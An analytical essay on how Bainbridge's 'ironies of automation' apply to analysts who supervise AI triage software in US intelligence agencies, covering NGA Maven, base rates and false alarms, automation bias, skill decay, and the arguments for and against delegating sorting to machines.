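# Ironies of automation in the supervision of intelligence analysis software

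## What triage software does in an intelligence service, and what is left to the analyst

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning collected material, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and reports from spies, into judgements a government can act on. In *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a missile site or listen in on a plot themselves, so they have a service observe and interpret for them. The services have now started to delegate some of this work to software, which goes through much of the incoming material before any person does and determines what an analyst sees and in what order. Such software is called machine triage, and a supervising analyst checks and corrects its sorting instead of doing the sorting. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne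 Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people the hardest parts of a job while removing the practice those parts need. Her argument may apply to supervising analysts.

Most of what the public knows about machine triage concerns the United States, and much of that comes from officials' speeches.

### From collection to finished report

A satellite photograph of an airfield starts with a request, for example from a military command that wants to know whether bombers have moved. Collection managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, work out which satellite should look and when. Software is entering even this step. The NRO (2026), the office that runs the government's spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites and expects the growth to exceed what human operators can manage. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*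 (GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, means imagery and location data) describes a service that will continuously present options to the collection managers.

Once the image is down, a computer-vision model, which is software trained on labelled pictures, marks the objects in it. NGA's main program for this is NGA Maven. Other tools compare the new image with older ones, flag changes and alert an analyst to look at a particular spot. NGA Maven can be confused with Maven Smart System because of the name. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA Maven analyses imagery, while Maven Smart System is a package from the company Palantir that pulls many kinds of source into one interface. Maven Smart System displays a detected object inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS says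 software can largely take over counting vehicles or people, but analysts still have to review and validate the labels.

After triage, analysts still do most of the work. If an airfield has eleven bombers where it had six last week, that might mean an exercise, a dispersal before an attack, or a closed runway somewhere else. An analyst has to decide which, say how sure they are, and explain this in writing to a reader who has never seen the airfield.

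An intercepted voice message takes a different route, which is less fully documented. No service has published the whole path, so this account combines statements about several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects the message along with millions of others. Its software identifies speakers and translates from more than 90 languages, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, and analysts use the results to find the small fraction worth their time. There is little doubt that such tools exist, since NSA officials have named "speaker identification" and "human language processing" among the agency's uses of AI. How well they work is less clear. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, cited those remarks in a lawsuit seeking records about the NSA's AI, and the agencies had released none when it filed suit.

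An NSA official explained the sorting step in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*. A trained person reads a subset of a large pile of documents and marks which ones matter. A model learns from those marks, then scores the rest far faster than a person could read them. Two limits follow from this, though the official did not mention them. The scores can be no better than the judgment of the person who marked the sample, and if the adversary changes its habits after the marking, the scores will still reflect the old ones.

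The analyst then reads the messages that get through, perhaps in machine translation, and judges whether the speaker is well informed, boasting, or aware that someone is listening. A message may next go to an all-source analyst, who compares it with imagery, open sources and agents' reports. Software already summarises some of that other material. The CIA's OSIRIS platform, as The Cipher Brief describes it, uses language models to condense open-source data and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. Drafting is the newest step to involve software. The finished report has to meet the standards of tradecraft, the methods analysts use to judge sources, weigh evidence and state conclusions, and the CIA intends to have software check drafts against those standards too.

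### Four functions a machine can take over

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in a 2000 paper on types and levels of automation, divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four functions:

1. gathering information, which includes sensing it and putting it in order;
2. analysing it, which covers inference, prediction and combining several readings into one;
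3. choosing between courses of action;
4. carrying out the choice.

A designer can automate each of these a little or a lot, independently of the others.

Machine triage belongs to the first two functions, gathering and analysis. Ranking and filtering count as gathering because they organise what comes in. Naming the object in the yellow box, translating a sentence and summarising a file count as analysis because each contains an inference that could be wrong. Within gathering, the paper separates ranking and highlighting, which leave the raw material in view, from filtering, which removes some of it. This matters a good deal to supervising analysts, who can scroll down if they distrust a ranking but see nothing on the screen to make them suspect that the filter has dropped a message.

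The line between the second function and the third is less firm in practice. Some features of Maven Smart System clearly perform the third function. According to CSIS, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. But a filter also determines, less visibly, what can be reported, because nobody will write a report about a message that nobody read.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

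Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day and 20 of them show a mobile missile launcher. The base rate, the share of all items that the analyst is looking for, is 0.2%. The software flags 18 of the 20 launcher images. It also flags 1% of the other images, about 100, because of fuel trucks and odd shadows. These are false alarms, harmless items treated as relevant. The two unflagged launcher images are misses if nobody notices them. A miss is a relevant item, or an error, that goes unnoticed.

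This is a good detector, which catches 90% of the launchers and correctly passes over 99% of the other images, but only 18 of the 118 images it flags, about 15%, show a launcher. Launchers are so rare that the 1% of empty images flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of launchers it catches.

The supervising analyst now has two jobs. One is to go through the 118 flagged images, where a real launcher turns up every six or seven pictures. The other is to find the two missed launchers among some 9,880 unflagged images, or one in roughly 5,000. Nobody is going to look at all of the unflagged images, since the service bought the software to spare people that work.

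The agency could set the software to flag more readily. It might then catch 19 launchers but raise 250 false alarms. That would change its response bias (how readily an observer reports a signal) but not its sensitivity (how well the observer tells signal from noise). Both terms apply to human observers as much as to software. A better model would have higher sensitivity and could produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Misses would then be even rarer, and a person would be even less likely to come across one.

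Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to overlook what it did not flag. An analyst shows the first form by taking a fuel truck for a launcher because the software drew a box around it. The second occurs when an analyst opens one of the two missed images, sees no box and moves on, though they would have spotted the launcher unaided. This second form is probably the greater worry for triage, because somebody at least looks at an image that was wrongly flagged.

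### How far deployment has gone

NGA has said the most in public. Maven began as a Pentagon project in 2017, and NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. In May 2025 NGA's director, Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January of that year. Ten months later the agency's deputy director, Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, told a House subcommittee that it had over 30,000. Growth has evidently slowed but is still fast. Markham also said NGA's own workforce was a little over 15,000, so at least about half of the users must work elsewhere. Neither official said how many users are trained as imagery analysts.

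That testimony also contains the closest thing to an official measure of how much of the work software does. According to Markham, tools for change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition do about 30% of "basic analytic work". He did not define the phrase, and the figure does not show how much human checking the 30% still requires. Military commands had also reported that NGA Maven cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases".

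NGA clearly uses all this daily. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, which would give each member of the agency's staff well over a hundred to validate daily, even if they did nothing else. The agency also uses AI to sift the detections, so the analyst validates what gets through two layers of triage. The same speech includes a smaller example involving text, in which NGA's Maritime Safety Office categorises 1,100 automated messages a day with 35% fewer data-entry errors than before. This is one of the few published error figures for any such system, although it measures data-entry errors rather than missed warnings.

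In 2025, NGA began putting a standard notice, "machine-generated GEOINT", on finished products made without human hands. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that the notice includes a matrix of the steps a machine performed, such as whether it interpreted the image or only sent out the result. In the terms of the 2000 paper, interpreting the image is the second function and sending out the result is the fourth. Where a machine did both, the analyst has nothing left to do before release, and the checking passes to the reader. The agency's director expected commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to use the notice to ask further questions, but they are busy and few of them can read a satellite image.

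The next director, Michele Bredenkamp, described a tidier division in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She assigned volume, speed and pattern recognition to AI, and context and critical thinking to people, who would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". But triage comes first, so by the time a person thinks critically about an item, the software has already estimated whether it might matter.

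Maven Smart System has spread at least as widely. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that all the US combatant commands use it, and that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked. CSIS infers about 80,000 users, from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The starting number may belong to the wrong program, because NGA also gave a figure of 20,000 that month for NGA Maven. Analysts still have the job of validating labels, but they may not have much time for it. Whitworth said Army leaders want units to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, which is a goal rather than a description of current practice. If the 20 people in a Fort Bragg targeting cell that uses both Mavens split the thousand between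 them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The gap between announced and known use is wider at the CIA. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. A project may be anything from an experiment to a tool on every desk, and Ellis did not break the number down in his speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the report in its title, while Government Executive reported only that AI generated it. It is not public whether a person chose the question, picked the sources or read the draft.

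Ellis spent the rest of the speech on the future. AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help with triage, flag trends for people to review, and help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of a report. Semafor reported that Ellis promised them on all those platforms within two years. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Ellis said the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. That may be true, but deciding whether to agree with a drafted judgement is different from forming one. Officers managing teams of agents would be supervising from even further away, possibly across all four functions. The agency does not seem inclined to wait. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that its director, John Ratcliffe, said in the summer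 that there is no risk-free approach to new technology.

The NSA is the reverse case, with long use and little disclosure. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency had been building AI into its systems for decades and now wanted access to every available model, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. In September, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was looking at how to use AI for triage, and that its cybersecurity chief expected tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". The older tools for speech, translation and document sorting were already doing triage, so the plan presumably concerns newer, more general models. Nothing public shows that analysts rely on those yet. Kosiba said that creative thought would stay with the analysts, and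 that people give final approval on whether the agency's AI systems comply with laws and regulations. That approval covers a system as a whole, so it does not help an analyst identify which messages the system wrongly set aside.

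## Bainbridge's argument and how it carries over to intelligence analysis

Process plants had already gone through a similar change by the early 1980s. Computers had taken over much of the running of the plant, and the people who used to run it now watched the computers. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves people with work they are badly placed to do. She reported no experiment of her own but reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, with examples from process plants and flight decks. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

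### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge writes that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers' own mistakes can be a major cause of trouble in a running plant. The operator is also left with whatever designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks were not chosen to suit people's strengths, and may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

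Intelligence services automated for a different reason, the volume of data. Going through all of it would take millions of analysts, according to *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. The work left to people is still similar. Software that finds missile launchers handles the clear photographs, and the analyst gets the ones with netting, snow and long shadows. The FBI uses AI to assess and prioritise incoming tips, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). Clear tips are presumably the easiest to rank, so staff would spend more of their time on vague ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same pattern with AI agents, where people step in only for complex edge cases and critical failures.

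Bainbridge adds that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. This seems plausible for an image analyst, who learns what an ordinary airfield looks like by seeing hundreds of them.

The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor whether the machine is working properly and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

### What a takeover requires

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. This part of the argument carries over least well to intelligence analysis, because it concerns timing and touch.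 The closest equivalent in an analyst's work is a perceptual skill, such as telling a launcher from a fuel truck by its shadow, and evidence about control skills is little help in judging whether that fades.

Automation also puts operators' knowledge at risk. People recall best what they use often, and an operator's understanding of a process grows only through use and feedback on what worked. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace this experience. Operators most need this understanding when they have to devise a response to a fault that no procedure covers. The equivalent for an analyst is knowing how a particular brigade normally moves, or how a particular source exaggerates. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) say in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* that it takes about seven years for an analyst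 to count as an expert.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to feedback. A plant operator working by hand often sees the result of an action within seconds. An analyst who concludes that bombers moved for an exercise may wait months to find out. If no attack comes, the analyst may have been right, or the enemy may have changed its mind. Dstl notes that in military cases, often nobody knows what the right choices were. If sorting by hand never gave analysts much feedback, they may have learned less from it than operators learned from running a plant, and so would lose less through automation. But an analyst who sorts by hand at least sees the items they reject and may remember one when a later report makes it important, while an analyst who supervises the software may never have seen it.

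The operator also needs a current picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They kept predictions and decisions in their heads rather than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such picture. A supervising analyst, by contrast, may look at flagged items all day and feel up to date, but the software selected those items, so the analyst doesn't see anything it failed to flag.

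Bainbridge cites research suggesting that people remember data better the more they have had to think about its meaning. She speculates that operators may therefore learn little from a display so clear that they don't need to think. The same concern applies readily to an analyst who reads a chatbot's summary of forty reports instead of the reports themselves.

Bainbridge also argued that automated plants depended on the skills of their first supervisors, who were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The same is probably true of triage, since many of today's supervising analysts presumably learned by doing the sorting themselves. A service can lose that experience quickly. Patterson and colleagues reported that 30% of the analysts at the US National Air Intelligence Center would be eligible to retire within five years, and that military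 personnel with no experience of analysis were due to replace many of them. These recruits stayed for three or four years and normally spent the first year getting security clearance.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's watchkeeping experiments to argue that nobody can monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy figures without taking them in.

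She thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The operator would have to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment, and keep up with a machine that weighs more factors and works faster. In practice, the operator can only judge whether the machine's decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to control the plant, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess those decisions.

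For machine triage this is only partly true. An intelligence service installs the software because it is faster than people, but speed does not make it more accurate on any one item. A trained analyst who looks carefully at an image of a launcher that the software missed will probably see the launcher. Checking the sorting as a whole is much harder, because nobody has a list of that day's important items to compare it with. Translation is even harder to check, because an analyst who does not know the language cannot verify a single sentence.

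Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get practice from frequent alarms. The argument applies well to triage. If the launcher software that misses two images a day were replaced by a version that misses two a year, analysts would have almost no examples from which to learn how it fails. Managers would also struggle to justify paying for training to catch so few errors.

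The work may be unpleasant as well. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She described the supervisor's job as very boring but very responsible. Some analysts have complained of something similar, telling Dstl that they felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

### Where an analyst's desk differs from a control room

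A fault in a plant usually pushes a temperature or pressure out of its normal range sooner or later, which can set off an alarm, but there is no such signal when a filter discards a relevant report. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, compared control rooms with intelligence analysis for the US Air Force. They wrote that engineers can define normal ranges for machinery, but that analysts often disagree about what is abnormal, and settling this may be part of the analysis. They added that no system could reliably pick out descriptions of abnormal states in text, though language models can now do this with a good deal of text.

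A model that checks the items a filter has discarded is a second filter, and it will miss some items too. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific task omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise mention. The paper predicts that a clinician who defers to such a model will not find the omission independently. The clinician can still examine the patient, but a filter may leave an analyst with nothing to examine. Bainbridge's operator is ill prepared for an emergency but at least gets an alarm, whereas the analyst may not know that there is anything to take over.

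An item can also become relevant after the software has discarded it. Woods and colleagues point out that data that seem unimportant on average can be critical in a particular situation. A report that a rear depot has ordered extra stretchers might mean nothing on Monday but be a warning of war by Friday, when other reports have shown troops moving. The software made no mistake by any standard the service had on Monday, so a check that day would not have flagged the decision to discard the report.

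People who know that an intelligence service is watching them can change their behaviour or try to deceive it, which an industrial plant cannot do. Bainbridge came closest to this problem when she warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. An adversary who learns what a filter ignores can hide things there. The launchers that the filter misses are then the ones the adversary most wants to hide, rather than a random tenth. Human supervision is more valuable in these conditions but no easier, because deception works on analysts too.

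Much intelligence analysis allows hours or days, whereas a control room allows seconds or minutes. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and an analyst who lacks a current picture can spend a day reading to get one. Her argument about takeover is therefore probably much weaker for analysis, though not for a targeting cell that has about a minute for each decision.

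But extra time does not help people who have no reason to doubt their first explanation. Strauch's (2017) review *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes a pipeline rupture in Michigan in 2010. Alarms went off in the control centre almost immediately, but the operators attributed them to a harmless break in the flow of oil. They ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them about the rupture. An intelligence analyst can just as easily stick to a wrong first explanation.

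The night-shift operators Bainbridge describes could switch to manual control, but analysts often have too much material to process by hand. One analyst told Patterson and colleagues about a request, due within 24 hours, for everything known about the command structures of a country that nobody had been following. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and the analyst could scan about 15,000 in a day. An analyst who takes over from automated triage therefore has to do something narrower than the machine's whole job, such as searching again with different terms or reading a sample of the documents it discarded.

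Manual analysis was never complete either. In the same study, ten professional analysts spent three to four hours investigating the failure of the European rocket Ariane 501, using keyword search on about 2,000 documents. All ten missed relevant information. One analyst narrowed a search from 725 results to 419, opened 28, and never saw three of the nine most useful documents because neither search had returned them. Keyword search is itself a filter, so newer triage software often replaces a cruder filter rather than careful reading by an analyst.

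### How later authors extended the argument

Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's predictions with later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and a second senior officer entered the wrong sea conditions into an automated navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They handed over to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. The mate switched to manual steering and made the turns larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate, and may be unable to tell a system fault from their own error.

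Strauch added that automation can hide weaknesses people already had. The captain of an airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing on a second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly the instrument approaches and controlled only the speed himself. This worked in clear weather, but on a snowy night he let the speed fall too low. Drafting software could hide an analyst's weaknesses in much the same way, because readers would see competent reports until the software handled a problem badly.

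These accidents illustrate Bainbridge's argument more than they test it, because Strauch chose cases that fit and a successful takeover seldom leads to an accident report. He also notes that accidents have become rarer as automation has spread. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. By 2017, the country had not had a fatal commercial jet accident since 2013. Strauch credits more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. The decline is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since she predicted that people would struggle when automation failed, not that it would fail more often. But it shows that a system can become much safer without resolving her ironies.

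In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) asks what changes when automation learns from data. The central concept is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley argues that the more reliable automation is, and the more of the work it does, the less likely its supervisors are to have this awareness when they need it.

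The paper lists five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is based partly on ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and is less convincing now. The others apply even when the software is good. People find it hard to learn how an AI system behaves, partly because it can change. An analyst may know that a model confuses launchers with fuel trucks, but that could stop being true after the agency retrains the model. Bias in the training data is hard to see, and people tend to anchor on a machine's recommendation and let it guide their search for evidence.

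People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Driving is very different from analysis, but an analyst with a tidy queue of ranked items could easily misjudge their own awareness too.

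The last irony concerns fluent language. A well-written answer can leave out where the information came from, how old it is and whether other sources contradict it. Tradecraft depends on these details, so this may be Endsley's most important addition for intelligence work.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, applied Bainbridge's argument to software that produces text and code. They reviewed studies of users, mainly programmers working with early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and found four recurring problems. Users moved from producing work to evaluating it, the tools disrupted the order in which they worked, suggestions interrupted them, and easy tasks became easier while hard ones became harder. In one study, programmers more often failed to finish their tasks with Copilot than with ordinary autocomplete. Some said they struggled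 to find errors in code they had not written.

The results on speed and failure are weak evidence about today's much better tools. But the shift from producing work to evaluating it comes from the division of labour, not the quality of the tool, so CIA officers who receive drafts of key judgements would experience it too. They might find evaluation harder than programmers do, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

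### Four ways to miss the same launcher

People often call a supervisor who missed something "complacent" or "out of the loop", but these words can cover quite different failures. For example, a supervising analyst might open an image the software did not flag and overlook the launcher in it.

| Failure | Why the analyst missed the launcher | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | After hundreds of empty images, the analyst was hardly looking. | A warning that this image contained something |
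| Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, a poor grasp of the current situation because a machine has been handling it | The analyst had not followed the brigade and did not know that its launchers had left their base. | A briefing on the brigade |
| Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use | The analyst could once recognise a launcher under netting but no longer can. | Earlier practice |
| Deference, a form of automation bias | The analyst suspected a launcher but saw no box around it and dropped the idea. | Seeing the image before learning the software's result |

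The failures can feed one another. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together erode the skill, so deference leads to skill decay. The two still need different remedies, and both *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treat them as separate risks. Skill decay also differs from never having had the skill, which is the problem of a junior analyst who has only ever supervised software.

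Bainbridge's argument does not depend on all four. Inattention is enough to make monitoring unreliable, and either unfamiliarity or skill decay is enough to spoil a takeover. Deference is unnecessary, because an operator who completely distrusted the computer would still lose practice while it ran the plant. Her point about the "impossible task" depends on none of them, since even an alert and skilled operator could not keep up with the machine. Most of her argument would therefore still apply to analysts who did not defer to their software.

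The relative importance of these problems is different in machine triage. Unfamiliarity matters less when an analyst has time to read, but inattention matters more because no alarm makes up for it. Deference also matters, because every item reaches the analyst with a rank or label, or conspicuously without one. Skill decay is the hardest to make up for while working, since an analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher will miss it however long and carefully they look.

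## The case for delegating triage and the replies to Bainbridge

Bainbridge asked how automation affects the people who supervise it. Advocates of more machine triage usually start by asking what would happen to the material if no machine sorted it.

### More material than anyone can read

The consultancy Deloitte cites an estimate by an NGA director that, if trends held, the work would need more than 8 million imagery analysts, over 500 times NGA's present workforce. The estimate unrealistically assumes that somebody looks at every image, but it does show that hiring cannot close the gap. Weinbaum and Shanahan, of the RAND research institute and the Pentagon, warned in 2018 that failing to treat data as a strategic asset would give adversaries time and space. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, according to DiMolfetta.

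In the launcher example, the service would find more launchers by delegating even if Bainbridge were right about every weakness of the supervisor. Suppose the analysts have time for 500 of the day's 10,000 images. If they pick at random, they will find one launcher on average. Experienced analysts would look first at the most likely places and might find five. With the software, they start with the 118 flagged images, 18 of which show launchers. Even if boredom makes them overlook a third of those 18, they find 12 and still have time for 382 other images.

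This calculation treats all launchers as equally important and equally well hidden. It also compares having the software with not having it, so it doesn't show that a service can neglect its analysts' skills once the software is running.

The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* has published a far more ambitious plan. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue that the volume of data and the need for immediate answers have outgrown the traditional intelligence cycle, in which a service collects, processes, analyses and disseminates in turn. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two work on digital and AI strategy at the agency. They want teams of people and AI systems to do all four steps at once, and they describe three phases. In the first, officers stop collecting and processing data by hand and instead oversee AI systems and verify their outputs,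 which makes them supervising analysts. In the second, the AI becomes a collaborator that combines sources and can "synthesize new data to fill gaps". In the third, it independently monitors world events and finds and exploits chances to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategy and final decisions.

Two details of the plan would make a supervisor's job harder. AI systems would manage the flow of information between teams, so machine triage would affect what analysts learn from their colleagues as well as from collection. And if software fills a gap in the data with an estimate, analysts need to know that it is an estimate, but the plan does not explain how they would know.

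Competition is another reason to delegate. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that intelligence agencies need radical change to meet their customers' demands, and that without it they could be "obsolete" before they know it. An earlier article, *Transforming Intelligence Production Through Lean Start-up Methods* (Schlickenmaier, 2023), noted that commercial satellite imagery led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and that companies can now intercept signals from space. An agency that sorted by hand to keep its analysts in practice might lose its readers to such competitors. That is a good reason to work quickly, but it has no bearing on whether supervisors will catch the software's errors.

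Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, treats intelligence as itself a delegation, a premise that could support either side. Policymakers already depend on work they cannot repeat, so software only adds another delegation. But a policymaker can ask an analyst to defend a conclusion, and can stop trusting one who is often wrong, while an analyst is much less able to hold a filter accountable. Martin also says the original delegation is meant to reduce uncertainty and give the customer an advantage. By that standard, handing triage to software is justified only where the policymaker ends up better informed.

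### Does delegation free analysts to use their judgement?

Supporters also expect delegation to improve the part of the job that people keep. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* predicts that with fewer tasks and better data, analysts will have more "strategic bandwidth" to apply their expertise. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* gives the most detailed version of this idea, from people building a new intelligence team around AI with corporate clients in mind. In their design, the system does the high-volume triage and flagging, and an analyst accepts the result, challenges it, or adds context that the system lacks. The system then stores the analyst's judgement along with the source and the step that brought it to the analyst's attention, and nobody may revise the judgement afterwards.

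This makes it possible to score analysts. The article suggests the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the analyst's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gives a 70% chance of an attack scores 0.09 if the attack comes and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Over many judgements, the scores show how well an analyst forecasts, and the stored reasoning may show which source the analyst trusted too much.

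Scoring supervising analysts' judgements every week is probably the best answer to Bainbridge that supporters of delegation have. These analysts would get far more feedback than analysts who sorted messages by hand, and might learn faster. However, nobody records a judgement about a message that the filter discarded. If an attack comes after an analyst gave it a 30% chance, the record can show how the analyst weighed the reports that arrived, but not that the filter discarded a crucial one.

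The Cipher Brief piece also acknowledges that recording judgements does not by itself make them more accurate, and that the method does not yet have a long track record. One reason it gives for keeping judgement with people is that a model's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached a conclusion. The same problem affects triage, since a supervisor who asks the software why it set a message aside may get a plausible but wrong answer.

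Analysts may not spend the time they save on judgement. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, warns that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. A service could therefore get good results from its new software for several years while its analysts' understanding got worse. Some of the saved time might go into making more targeting decisions, given the Army's goal of a thousand an hour.

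Supporters of delegation concede much to Bainbridge, because nearly all of them rely on people to check the software. Grunspan and colleagues want officers to learn to manage AI tools, question their outputs and exercise judgement and ethics. They neither propose that officers keep practising the work the software takes over nor explain how an officer who has never done that work would recognise a bad output.

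The claim that delegation is necessary would be doubtful if analysts read random samples of what a filter had discarded and kept finding items that changed their conclusions. A service might then do better with a cruder filter and more reading. The claim that delegation frees analysts to use their judgement is easier to test. It would fail if their Brier scores did not improve after software took over the sorting, or if they spent the saved time clearing more flags.

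### Are the ironies faults of design?

Another reply is that supervisors do fail, but because their jobs are badly designed. Almost anyone would do badly at a job that involves looking through thousands of empty images to spot the one that matters. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the tasks used in vigilance experiments cause the decline in attention that the experiments measure. Dstl takes this approach to intelligence work through human-centric design, which it defines as making technology work for people instead of making people work in ways that put the technology first.

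Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, trace the trouble to how engineers think about people. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work by asking which functions people should perform and which machines should. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this comparison treats a person as an unreliable machine part. Engineers then try to make people less variable through training, procedures, design and automation. But most systems keep working because people vary what they do to suit the situation. Work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it, and people fill the gap by improvising.

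In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed the channels, and rearranged the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. A manager who saw only the finished operations could have concluded that the equipment worked well.

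Something similar could easily happen with triage. An analyst who distrusts a filter might keep a private list of search terms and run them every morning. If the service later banned these searches as a waste of time, its figures would look better until the filter missed something the list would have caught.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how people can be blamed for flaws in a design. Boeing had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training, and nobody told them about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker object to the accusations some people then made against the pilots. An analyst is in a comparable position if the service retrains a filter without telling them what the filter now ignores, and whatever they then miss has little to do with how alert they are.

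Hollnagel and Dekker also describe an assumption that Bainbridge did not discuss explicitly, that a machine can replace a person in one part of a system without changing the rest. This fails when the parts depend on each other. Analysts who sort images themselves become familiar with ordinary ones, but they don't gain that familiarity when software does the sorting and gives them the relevant images. A related problem is that a machine can respond only to inputs it has rules for, so designers restrict users to those inputs. If a screen offers only "launcher" and "not a launcher", an analyst cannot use it to report that the object is a fuel truck that should not be there.

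*A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (National Academies, 2019) is more hopeful about what designers can do. It describes software that would put two analysts in touch when their searches overlap, look for evidence for and against their leading hypotheses, and flag information that fits no existing model. These features would encourage analysts to think rather than just approve the software's output. The survey also says the software would improve by learning which items analysts rate as relevant. This could backfire, because an analyst who wrongly dismissed a kind of report would teach the software to stop showing it.

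*The ironies of ‘human factors’* extends Bainbridge's argument, though readers could take it as a rebuttal. Hollnagel and Dekker say that the gap between imagined and actual work is irreducible, so no redesign would remove it. Bainbridge never claimed that her ironies were a law, and she proposed remedies. How much a good design can achieve remains in dispute.

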